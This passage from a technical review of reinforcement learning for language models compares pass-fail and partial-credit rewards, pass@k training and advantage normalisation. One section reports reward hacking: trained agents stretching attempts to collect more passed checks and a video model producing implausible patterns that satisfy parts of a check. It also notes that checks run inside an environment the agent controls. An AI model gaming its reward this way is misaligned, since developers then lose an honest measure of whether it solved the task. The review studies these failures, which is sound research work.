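The policy's limited memory explains why those six sequences disappeared, but not why 111 and 222 did. A policy that varied the first token and then copied it could have kept all three. It would have passed every time and scored higher on the objective, because it would have stayed closer to the base model. The final collapse must therefore come from the gradient ascent. Dymetman also found that a policy able to represent the filtered model exactly still collapsed when training started from the base model with a small β. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced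 the collapse, which suggests lowering β gradually.

### Raising passes and lowering failures

In Dr. GRPO, each group's advantages add up to zero, so the upward push on passes balances the downward push on failures. Decugis and colleagues changed this balance by dividing the advantages of failures by a number δ. In the earlier example of two passes in eight attempts, setting δ to 0.5 doubles each failure's advantage from −0.25 to −0.5, so the group's advantages add up to −1.5.

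When δ was above 1, which gives passes extra weight, entropy collapsed in these experiments. Passing answers resemble one another. In the 7B model, their internal representations were 2.4 to 4.4 times as correlated as those of failing answers. Reinforcing passes alone therefore keeps pushing the model in the same few directions.

Values below 1 raise entropy, but in an unhelpful way. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so lowering a sampled token raises the others. At a given position, a token j that no attempt sampled has its score pushed by

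$$-\,\pi(j) \sum_i A_i .$$

The push on the score of a token the model never samples is zero when the advantages balance and upwards when failures outweigh passes. If the token has a probability of one in a million, the push is tiny, and plain gradient ascent would barely move the score. But most developers use the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a tiny push that always points the same way produces a step of normal size. As a result, the scores of all unsampled tokens rise together, whatever the prompt.

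Decugis and colleagues prove this for a simplified optimiser that keeps only the sign of each gradient, and their simulations show the same effect with Adam for very rarely sampled tokens. As predicted, in models trained with unbalanced advantages, the main change to the output layer had the same sign for more than 99.9% of the vocabulary, including Thai and Arabic tokens that are useless for writing code.

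The best balance depended on the model. The 7B runs used δ = 0.3 or 0.5, and the 32B run used 0.8, which is close to balanced. Decugis and colleagues suggest that a small model's passing answers rely on a few brittle patterns, so reinforcing them is riskier. Even at 7B, extra weight on failures had mixed results. With δ = 0.5, pass@1 on LiveCodeBench was 35.7% and pass@100 was 60.5%, both about 2 points below Dr. GRPO. On AIME 2024, pass@1 rose from 37.9% to 43.1%. Decugis and colleagues advise starting with balanced advantages and adding weight to failures only if entropy collapses.

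In this comparison, methods with higher entropy tended to produce less diverse output. Yue and colleagues reached a compatible result when they raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, until its entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

### Training for pass@k

If training lowers pass@k, a developer can train for pass@k directly. Decugis and colleagues describe two ways to do so. In one, by Tang and colleagues, an attempt gets an advantage of 1 if it is the only pass in a group of k. Every other attempt gets 0, because removing it would not change whether the group contains a pass. Most groups then provide no training signal. With k = 8, a group has exactly one pass 28% of the time when the pass rate is 5%, and 3% of the time when it is 50%.

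A method by Chen and colleagues uses more of the data. It draws a larger group of G attempts and calculates the share of all possible subsets of k attempts that contain at least one pass. With F failures in the group, this share is

$$R_k = 1 - \binom{F}{k} \Big/ \binom{G}{k}.$$

The advantage of a pass is $(1-R_k)/\sqrt{R_k(1-R_k)}$, and failures get negative advantages that balance the total. For k = 4 and a group of eight:

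| Passes out of 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, advantage of a pass | +2.65 | +1.73 | +1.00 | +0.77 or less |
| Pass@4 training, advantage of a pass | +1.00 | +0.52 | +0.12 | 0 |

With five passes, any four attempts include at least one, so the group has nothing left to improve.

Neither method removes the tie that Dymetman describes. On a single prompt, pass@k depends only on the pass rate, so a policy that always repeats one correct answer also has a perfect pass@k. The extra weight on hard prompts does not reward different solutions to the same prompt.

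The cost shows up at pass@1. Decugis and colleagues compared Tang and colleagues' method, with k = 8, with Dr. GRPO on the 7B model:

| Test | Pass@1, Dr. GRPO | Pass@1, pass@8 training | Pass@100, Dr. GRPO | Pass@100, pass@8 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.6% | 48.3% | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.4% | 33.8% | 62.5% | 61.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 37.9% | 35.7% | 81.4% | 82.1% |
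| AIME 2025 | 24.6% | 24.4% | 68.3% | 70.4% |

On programming, the method lost about 4 points of pass@1 and gained nothing at pass@100. The differences on AIME are within the reported spread. The loss on programming may come from ignoring failures and most passes rather than from optimising for pass@k, since two other pass@k methods in the comparison, for k = 2 and k = 8, reached 39.7% and 38.0% at pass@1 on LiveCodeBench v6.

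### Rewarding coverage

Another remedy is to make the filtered model itself the target. The KL divergence is not symmetric, so the direction of the comparison matters. Measured from the policy to the filtered model, the divergence is infinite for any policy that gives a failing answer even a tiny probability, which every ordinary language model does. Dymetman recommends the opposite direction:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_* \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_{y\ \text{passes}} p_*(y) \log \frac{p_*(y)}{\pi(y)},$$

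where $p_*$ is the filtered model and π is the policy. This quantity, the forward KL, becomes very large if the policy nearly abandons any answer that the filtered model gives. Minimising it amounts to supervised training on passing answers sampled from the frozen base model. Because the base model stays fixed, the training data do not narrow as the policy does. But if the base model passes only 1% of the time, each training example takes 100 attempts on average.

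A policy that cannot match the filtered model may fail often if it is trained to cover that model's range of answers. In the three-token experiment, the policy with the lowest forward KL passed only 39% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the collapsed policy. Dymetman reports that Kruszewski and colleagues (2026), a team that included him, used a family of divergences between the forward and reverse KL and found that settings closer to the forward KL gave more varied answers but lower precision. He also cites work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which replacing the usual KL penalty with the forward KL, or with a symmetric alternative, improved both pass@1 and pass@k. Greater coverage therefore need not lower single-attempt accuracy in a full-sized language model.

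## When does partial credit work better than pass or fail?

A pass-fail reward gives a program that fails one test out of twenty the same 0 as an empty file. If every attempt in a group fails, the policy learns nothing from that group. Many developers therefore use shaped rewards, which add graded or intermediate signals to the reward for final success. Partial credit is the most common kind.

### How much one mark can carry

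The average information in a pass-fail mark, measured in bits, depends only on the pass rate p:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The average information in a pass-fail mark peaks at 1 bit, when the pass rate is 50%. It falls to 0.29 bits at a pass rate of 5% and 0.08 bits at 1%. Most of that information comes from the rare passes. At a pass rate of 5%, a pass carries 4.3 bits and a failure only 0.07, so a policy that seldom passes mostly receives marks that carry almost no information.

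A pass-fail mark also doesn't show which step decided the outcome. Identifying one bad step among ten takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, but the mark provides at most 1 bit on average.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run that stalled for these reasons. A 14-billion-parameter model tried to repair real software bugs, using about ten shell commands per attempt. Its developers had fixed the instability of earlier runs, but after 146 steps only about 5% of attempts passed any test. The average reward was 0.18, slightly below its level at step 16. If rewards cannot exceed 1, those attempts added at most 0.05 to the average, so most of the reward must have come from something other than passing tests. This other reward did not lead the policy to working repairs.

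### How shaped rewards are computed

For programs, the usual choice is the share of tests passed. With K tests, and $s_k$ equal to 1 if the program passes test k and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k .$$

*Beyond Binary* (2026) treats the share of tests passed as a special case of a weighted sum, because a developer may want harder tests to count for more. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) also rewards earlier stages. Code that parses earns 0.2, code that runs without an error earns 0.4, and code that prints something earns 0.6 plus 0.4 times the share of tests passed. A program that prints a wrong answer and fails every test therefore earns 0.6.

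In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) base the reward on the number of checks passed rather than the share of checks passed. They trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks at a Linux command line, and the reward was the number of passed checks divided by 20. Passing 10 of 20 checks on a long task earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 on a short one earns 0.1, although the share is half in both cases.

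Other rewards measure the distance to a known target. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write one particular film quote and scored each attempt by its edit distance from the quote, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to match it. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator to show puzzles being solved. One puzzle, FlowFree, requires joining pairs of coloured dots with paths that fill a grid. Its reward gives up to 0.35 for keeping the original dots in place, 0.30 for connected regions of colour, 0.20 for filling the grid and 0.15 for valid paths.

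A process reward model grades the intermediate steps of a solution. It may be a network trained to do this or a general language model given instructions. Clay and colleagues used an instructed language model on a single AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. Such a grader can give credit for an intermediate result like factorising the left side into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. Theirs checked for five key parts of the correct solution and gave exponentially increasing credit for reaching each one.

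Graders often give different attempts the same score. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, found ties in 27% of comparisons on a set of command-line tasks. They average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the grader assigns to each, instead of taking the most likely score. The finer scores rank a successful attempt above a failed one in 77.5% of pairs, compared with 73.1% at the coarsest setting.

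Progress scores measure how much a step improved the prospects of success. One way to compute them is to complete the solution many times from just before the step and from just after it, and compare the pass rates. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, avoid the extra attempts by using the model's own probability of the known right answer. The score of step k is

$$C_k = \log \pi_\theta(\text{answer} \mid x, h_1,\ldots,h_k) - \log \pi_\theta(\text{answer} \mid x, h_1,\ldots,h_{k-1}),$$

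where x is the question and $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ are the steps. In one of their examples, the step that introduced the right theorem about cubic equations scored 4.83, which means that it made the right answer about 125 times more probable.

Developers can also combine several signals. In *Physics-R1*, Yang (2026) tested a five-part reward for physics problems: 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for putting an answer in the required box, 0.15 for recognisable units, 0.20 for a well-formed fraction in the working, and −0.25 for violating a conservation law. The total could not exceed 1.

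### When shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards can guide learning without changing which policy is best. Choose any function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to each state. For a move from state s to state s′, add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where γ is the discount factor. A policy is then optimal with the extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it, whatever Φ is. If an extra reward does not have this form, there are tasks in which it makes a worse policy the best one.

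Suppose an agent has to fix a bug and gets a bonus of 0.3 whenever it reproduces the bug. It can restore the original code and collect the bonus again. Alternatively, we can give the state "bug reproduced" a potential of 0.3 and every other state, including the end of the attempt, a potential of 0. With γ = 1, entering the state then adds 0.3 to the reward and leaving it subtracts 0.3.

| Attempt | Mark | Mark plus bonuses | Mark plus potential-based reward |
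|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the bug once, then fixes it | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Reproduces the bug five times, never fixes it | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. With γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel, so summing F over an attempt leaves the final potential minus the initial one. The theorem requires the final potential to be zero, so every attempt at a prompt receives the same total, −Φ(prompt). Partial credit cannot satisfy this condition, because it is meant to give some failed attempts more than others. A reward that did satisfy it would not affect GRPO, because subtracting the group mean removes any constant. It could only help a method that gives each step its own advantage.

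Partial credit can rank policies differently from pass or fail. On a problem with four tests, suppose one policy always passes three, and another passes all four in 60% of attempts and none in the rest. A reward equal to the share of tests passed gives the first policy an average of 0.75 and the second 0.60, although the first never solves the problem. A policy that always passes all four would score highest under either reward, so the conflict arises only if the model can't do that. With step graders that add up credit, even a correct answer may not score highest. If each approved step earns 0.2 and a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer with ten approved steps earns 2, while a right answer with two earns 1.4.

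Progress scores most closely match the theorem's form. If a fixed policy supplies the estimates of success, the scores for one attempt add up to its final mark minus the starting estimate, and this total ranks attempts exactly as the mark does. The intermediate terms also cancel in the sum of Yoon and colleagues' raw scores, but the total still includes the final log-probability of the right answer, which differs between attempts. Their potential shifts as the policy changes, and their method rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 so that no step gets a negative score.

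### Results at different starting pass rates

Partial credit can help most when nearly every group would otherwise contain only failures, so its benefit should depend on the starting pass rate. The table orders comparisons from four of these papers by that rate.

| Task | Before training | After pass-fail training | After training with a shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film quote, 1.7B model (Clay and colleagues) | 0.5% | 10.0% | nearly 50% |
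| FlowFree (Zhu and colleagues) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| One AIME problem, 7B model (Clay and colleagues) | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Olympiad physics, 8B model (Yang) | 8.0% | 25.6% | 19.2% |
| Film quote, after supervised training on it | 14.0% | 98.7% | lower |
| Five mathematics benchmarks, 7B model (Yoon and colleagues) | 26.5% | 49.6% | 52.6% |
| The AIME problem, after supervised training on it | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
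| Mazes (Zhu and colleagues) | 66.1% | 72.9% | 72.2% |

Shaped rewards won all three comparisons that started below 4%. Above that, the only clear gain is Yoon and colleagues' 3 points.

Clay and colleagues tested the idea most directly, because they changed the starting pass rate while keeping the task and model size the same. Supervised training on the film quote raised the 1.7B model's starting rate from 0.5% to 14%, and pass-fail training then worked almost perfectly. The edit-distance reward did worse from the same starting rate, probably because a near miss scores almost as high as the exact quote. On the AIME problem, supervised training eliminated the difference in performance between the two rewards.

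These conditions favoured partial credit, since the grader handled only one problem and had the important steps in advance. The starting pass rate also doesn't fully explain the results. With pass-fail rewards, a different 7B model went from writing the quote 3.5% of the time to 99.9%, after about 40 steps with little change, yet the pass rate on the AIME problem started at a similar level and reached only 10%.

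Zhu and colleagues found the same contrast between two puzzle tasks. Pass-fail training steadily raised the success rate on mazes over 1,000 steps but did not change it on FlowFree. Each group had 16 videos, so if every FlowFree puzzle had the same 2.4% chance of success per video, about a third of the groups would have contained at least one success. Successes were probably concentrated on a few easy puzzles, which would leave most groups without any. The graded reward tripled the success rate on FlowFree, but the model still failed more than nine puzzles in ten.

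Yoon and colleagues found gains of 2.5 to 3.0 points over Dr. GRPO on three models whose starting averages were between 24% and 27%. That counts against the idea that shaped rewards help only when passes are rare. However, for two of the models, most of the gain came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, and the other four benchmarks rose by about half a point on average. The method could also help at any pass rate because it gives each step its own advantage, which a single mark for the whole answer cannot do.

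Kwok and colleagues also report a small benefit on mathematics. With their graded reward, GRPO needed about 1.1 times fewer samples on MATH, and a different algorithm needed 1.8 times fewer on simulated robot tasks.

In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026), models learned to put the parts of a document back in order. Rewarding only a perfect order worked about as well as partial credit for a Llama model, but much worse for a Qwen model. The paper suggests that rare rewards made the Qwen run unstable. We would need to know how often each model produced a perfect order before training to tell whether that explains the difference.

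### What the T1 runs can show

T1 produced the largest improvement in this group of studies on realistic tasks, but the cause is hard to isolate. Yang, Shi and colleagues first used a pass-fail reward, which raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 43.8% to 47.2%. A later run used the number of passed checks as the reward and went from 49.4% to 64.0%.

The later run also had different training tasks, a starting model with extra supervised training, a pretrained value model and a fix for a mismatch between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them. According to the paper, no run isolates the effect of the reward. The value model alone could have had a large effect. In the pass-fail run it had no pretraining, and its explained variance began at −33.6, so its predictions initially added a lot of noise. In the later run,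 explained variance never fell below zero.

According to the paper, complete successes on the training tasks were too rare for a pass-fail reward to work. But the average reward at the start was 0.25, or about five passed checks, and the median task had only four checks. A few tasks with many checks could have raised that average, but the model may also have already been solving many of the shorter tasks.

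In a short trial with the same graded reward and tasks, GRPO did not improve. Its benchmark score was 51.7% at both step 10 and step 20, and the training reward showed no trend. The team then chose PPO.

### More signal, but no better programs

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained models with GRPO and with RLOO (REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline) for 768 steps, with 16 attempts per problem, and changed only the reward. The table gives average scores on two sets of programming problems.

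| Model and method | Pass@1, pass-fail | Pass@1, share of tests | Pass@16, pass-fail | Pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial credit never raised pass@1 by more than 0.3 points, and it lowered pass@16 every time. In the first row's run, it sped up early training, but the lead disappeared. The model learned to solve nearly the same problems under either reward, with agreement on 97% of the training set.

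The share of tests passed was a poor measure of how close a program was to being correct, although it gave more detailed rewards than pass or fail. Among groups with any variation in reward, 77.5% had at least three different values. Partial credit can reinforce a crude brute-force program that passes most tests but can't be improved into a full solution, and discourage a sound program that fails nearly all of them because of one small mistake. When no attempt in a group passed every test, the updates from partly successful programs tended to point in different directions and cancel out.

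After training with pass-fail rewards, the DeepSeek model solved 77% of the training problems at least once, so most problems could give it passing solutions to learn from. Li, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of tests passed for the first 256 steps, then switching to pass-fail rewards. This gave 40.6% at pass@1 and 57.8% at pass@16, almost exactly the same as using pass-fail rewards throughout. Giving harder tests more weight did not help either.

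### Why the five-part physics reward lost

Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model with each reward for 60 steps. Pass-fail led by 8.9, 4.9 and 6.4 points on three sets of open-ended physics problems and trailed by 0.7 on a fourth. Yang checked each problem before training on it and dropped those the policy always or never solved. Every remaining problem therefore had some passes, which removes the main advantage of partial credit.

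The paper explains the result by looking at how the five-part reward ranks wrong answers. Its example is a group of eight attempts at a problem whose answer is 19.6 newtons. Four attempts are correct, and the others fail in different ways:

| Final answer | Working | Pass-fail advantage | Five-part reward | Five-part advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 (four attempts) | varied | +1.00 | 1.00 | +0.96 |
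| 42.0 | units and a fraction | −1.00 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 42.0 | a fraction, no units | −1.00 | 0.30 | −0.83 |
| 19.8 | units, no fraction | −1.00 | 0.25 | −0.96 |
| none | rambling | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.59 |

The answer of 19.8 is off by only 1%, yet its advantage is twice as negative as that of the neatly presented 42.0. The extra terms don't separate the correct answers from one another, because the total is capped at 1. Over the training data, the five-part reward changed the order of 14.3% of within-group pairs of attempts, and 87% of those changes were among wrong answers.

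Presentation can outweigh correctness in the average reward. A policy that passes 10% of the time and presents every failure perfectly averages 0.505, while one that passes 40% of the time and earns nothing for its failures averages 0.40.

The explanation fits the results, but no experiment removed the extra terms one at a time to confirm it. The comparison also used a single seed. On the benchmark with the 8.9-point lead, pass-fail runs with three seeds had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The 6.4-point lead on olympiad problems is more reliable, because the standard deviation there was 1.7 points.

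### Collecting credit without solving the task

Any reward that gives credit for something short of success lets the policy earn more without succeeding. In trials for T1 with a smaller, 27-billion-parameter model, the number of turns per attempt grew out of control. Yang, Shi and colleagues attribute this to rewarding the number of passed checks, which can encourage the model to prolong an attempt to pass a few more. A length penalty did not stop the growth, and attempts went beyond 50 turns. In the main run, turns per attempt rose from about 10 to 21 and then levelled off. On the benchmark, however, the final model used 94 turns per task, up from 32 before reinforcement learning.

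The team's main defence was to reject training tasks with weak checks, leaked tests or easy shortcuts. The checks still run inside the environment that the agent controls, and no software monitors for tampering.

When Zhu and colleagues removed the KL penalty, the video model could also score by producing visually implausible patterns that satisfied parts of the check. A penalty coefficient of 0.04 kept the videos plausible.

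Step graders carry a similar risk, because the policy can learn to write steps that look good to the grader. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because of its experience with them, described earlier. Clay and colleagues describe the record of process reward models as mixed. They cite, among other works, *Reward under Attack* by Tiwari and colleagues (2026), which analyses how robust and how exploitable these models are.

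### When no attempt ever passes

Partial credit tends to work better than pass or fail when the pass rate is very low, but it can fail when the pass rate is zero. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested this on a search task in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* The model sees a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and has to find the path from the centre to a given end point. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model never succeeded on graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each.

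Dr. GRPO failed, as expected, and so did VinePPO, which scores each step by how much it changes the policy's pass rate. If every completion fails both before and after a step, that step scores zero, so these scores are as sparse as the final pass-or-fail reward. A method that rewards getting at least one success in several attempts also failed. All the methods succeeded on an easier version of the task, where the starting pass rate was about 20%.

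Prakash and Buvanesh also tried measuring progress with a second model that could already solve 65% or 85% of the hard graphs. At least half the steps then had nonzero scores, but the policy still never solved the task, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. The policy may have failed because it could not continue from steps that were useful to the stronger model.

Edit distance and lists of intermediate results avoid the first problem because they can score an attempt even if no continuation would pass. This is why they could work for Clay and colleagues at starting rates of 0.5% and 3.9%. However, after supervised training had driven the pass rate on the AIME problem to zero, the graded reward climbed to about 0.6 as the policy learned intermediate steps, but it never gave the right final answer.

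Prakash and Buvanesh succeeded by keeping the pass-fail reward and making half of the training graphs easier, with five branches of five nodes. The policy learned to search on those and eventually solved the hard ones as well. The easier graphs had to require the same skill as the hard ones, because otherwise the policy learned habits that didn't help on the hard graphs. With only two branches, it learned to try two and stop, and with branches of only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly.

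## What does normalisation do to partial credit?

Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are correct, but one earns 0.99 instead of 1.00 because it is slightly too long. Its reward is only 0.00875 below the mean, but GRPO divides that gap by the standard deviation, 0.0033, which gives the answer an advantage of −2.65. A wrong answer among seven correct ones would get the same advantage.

| Rewards in the group | Lowest reward minus the mean | Divided by the group's own standard deviation | Divided by 0.3 in every group |
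|---|---|---|---|
| Seven of 1.00, one of 0.99 | −0.009 | −2.65 | −0.03 |
| Seven of 1, one of 0 | −0.875 | −2.65 | −2.92 |

The long answer's advantage also depends on the rest of its group, even when its own reward stays at 0.99. If one of the other seven attempts fails, the standard deviation rises to 0.33 and the long answer gets an advantage of +0.35, almost as much as the +0.38 of the perfect answers.

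Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the gaps between a group's rewards and keeps only their relative spacing. The small constant that software adds to the standard deviation hardly helps here, since a value of 0.0001 only changes an advantage of −2.65 to −2.57.

With pass-fail marks, dividing by the standard deviation only changes how much a whole prompt counts, by a factor of at most about 1.5 in groups of eight. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, show that the effect is not limited to such a narrow range when rewards are fractional. They trained models to recommend films, books and music using online threads in which several people had answered each request. One of the rewards they tried was the share of those people who had named the recommended title. A title named by one person out of 40 earns 0.025, but if no other title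 in its group earns anything, the division gives it the same advantage as a title that all 40 had named.

One run with this reward became unstable after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. Another model, trained with controls on list length, did about as well with this reward as with a 0-or-1 reward for titles that anyone had named. Li, Jiang and colleagues therefore treat the 40-fold enlargement as a worst case.

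### When the update changes direction

With pass-fail rewards, GRPO's average update on a prompt points along the gradient of the pass rate. In *GradAlign*, Yang, Du and colleagues give a small counterexample showing that the average update may not point along the gradient of the expected reward when rewards are graded. A policy chooses among three answers with equal probability and has a separately adjustable score for each. The answers earn rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and each group contains two attempts.

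With two attempts, the division turns any gap into advantages of +1 and −1. The middle answer beats the worst one as often as it loses to the best one, so its average push is zero. But its reward of 1 is below the policy's average of 1.33, and the true gradient lowers its score:

| Answer's reward | True gradient | Average update after division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4/9 | −2/9 |
| 1 | −1/9 | 0 |
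| 3 | +5/9 | +2/9 |

Subtracting the mean without dividing gives exactly half the true gradient, so only the division changes the direction. The two directions differ by only about 11 degrees here, but they would differ by about 30 degrees if the best answer earned 100.

A larger error can occur when the policy strongly prefers one answer. Suppose it gives a concise correct answer 10% of the time, a slightly long correct answer 89% of the time and a wrong answer 1% of the time, for rewards of 1, 0.99 and 0. About 18% of pairs contain one concise and one long answer, while only 2% contain a wrong answer and a correct one. The division gives all these pairs updates of the same strength, so most of the updates come from a reward difference of only 0.01. On average, a small step makes the long answer less likely and both the concise and wrong answers more likely, and the average reward falls.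 Without the division, the wrong answer becomes less likely. The harm in this example is temporary, because the policy would eventually settle on the concise answer either way.

### Adding several rewards before dividing

Developers often reward a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length all at once. The usual method adds these rewards and normalises the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that this erases differences between groups. Their example has two attempts and two pass-fail rewards, so each total is 0, 1 or 2. The table shows the advantage of the better attempt, and the other gets the same with a minus sign. (They use the sample standard deviation.)

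| Totals of the two attempts | GRPO | Without division | GDPO, before its last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

GRPO can give an attempt that earns both rewards the same advantage as one that earns only one. GDPO instead normalises each reward separately within the group, multiplies the results by weights the developer chooses, and adds them up. It then normalises the totals over the whole batch so advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

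The order of weighting and division matters when a weight is small. In the opening example, the length penalty has a weight of 0.01, and GRPO's division cancels that weight when every answer is correct. GDPO applies the weight after dividing within the group, so the long answer gets an advantage of about −0.03 before the batch step.

Normalising each reward separately does not recover every lost difference between attempts. Liu, Dong and colleagues give the example of three attempts with marks of 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three attempts an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does too, because the two sets of normalised marks are exact opposites and cancel, although the paper states that GDPO's advantages would be nonzero.

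The first experiment trained models to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. These are averages over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Removing the division prevented the model from learning the format at all, probably because the format reward has a smaller range than the correctness reward. When a group's attempts differ only in format, GRPO scales that difference up to match the differences in other groups. Without the division, it stays at one point at most, while correctness can differ by six points in other groups. The same scaling that did harm in the opening example can therefore help when rewards have badly matched ranges.

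The mathematics experiment used one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit, GRPO | Over the limit, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

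Before training, 71% to 92% of these answers exceeded the limit, so both methods made answers much shorter but somewhat less accurate, and accuracy fell less with GDPO. Across all five benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate in ten comparisons, equally accurate in one, and less accurate by under a point in four. Its answers exceeded the limit less often in all fifteen.

Changing the rewards' weights was a poor way to prioritise among them. Halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how often the 7B model exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better: GDPO's AIME accuracy rose to 57.7%, with 12.3% of answers over the limit, while GRPO's rose to 53.3%, with 29.2% over. In a programming experiment with three rewards, the two methods' programs passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's had fewer bugs and its answers exceeded the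 length limit less often.

Unlike GRPO, GDPO normalises each reward separately and also applies a batch-wide step. Without the batch-wide step, some GDPO runs failed to converge. The main experiments do not apply that step to GRPO's summed reward, so they cannot show how much of the gain comes from separating the rewards. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) has since used GDPO to train a search agent.

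### Reinforcing the better failures

Subtracting the mean causes a different problem, with or without the division. In *CoRPO*, first titled *The Peril of Preference*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge which of two solutions is correct. The rewards were ordinal, meaning their order matters more than their exact size. A right judgement received 1 or 0.5, depending on its confidence, and a wrong one received −1 or −2.

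In one of the paper's examples, a wrong judgement earned −1 in a group with a mean reward of −1.125. Its advantage was +0.125, so training made it more likely. Seven rewards of −1 and one of −2 would give that mean. In that case, all eight judgements would be wrong, but GRPO would reinforce seven of them, and dividing by the group's standard deviation would raise their advantage to +0.38. In one batch from early in training, 18% of attempts were failures with a positive advantage.

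CoRPO replaces the group mean with

$$b = \max(R_{\text{min}},\ \text{group mean}),$$

where $R_{\text{min}}$ is the lowest reward that counts as correct, here 0. In the example, the judgement's advantage becomes −1, and a judgement that earned −2 would get −2. Once a group's mean exceeds the threshold, CoRPO works like GRPO and compares correct attempts with one another.

| Training task | Same task, GRPO | Same task, CoRPO | Other task, GRPO | Other task, CoRPO |
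|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging code | 67.1% | 65.5% | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Judging mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO was slightly less accurate on the training task and slightly more accurate on the other task. The test sets had only 196 and 157 items, so these small differences are weak evidence.

A positive advantage for a failure is also a smaller problem than it seems. In a large group, CoRPO's baseline is practically the same for every attempt, so subtracting it does not change the average update. With any such baseline, a failure worth −1 still gets a higher advantage than one worth −2, which is the purpose of partial credit. The higher baseline mainly makes the advantages add up to less than zero. Decugis and colleagues list CoRPO among the methods that optimise the plain pass rate when rewards are pass-fail, and warn that too much extra weight on failures can block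 learning. CoRPO's gains on the other task may come from this extra weight.

*GOPO* (2026) takes the opposite view of ordinal scores and keeps only their ranking. It uses learned reward models, whose scores may be reliable only as a ranking. According to *G3PO* (2026), GOPO's formula gives the best attempt +2 and the worst −2, with the rest spaced evenly between them. An answer that comes last by a hundredth of a point still gets −2. That is reasonable if only the order of the scores is meaningful, but it would be a poor way to treat the length penalty in the opening example.

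### Confining scores to the verifier's ranges

A reward model can give different scores to answers that a strict verifier scores the same, but it also makes mistakes. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of grader on 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to check automatically. The best rule-based verifier accepted 68% of the correct answers and no wrong ones. A reward model with a low threshold accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 46% of the wrong ones.

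Their method, HERO, uses the reward model only to rank answers with the same mark. Within each group, it rescales the reward model's scores r separately for failures and passes:

$$\text{failure: } -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\frac{r-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}, \qquad \text{pass: } 1-\beta + 2\beta\,\frac{r-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}.$$

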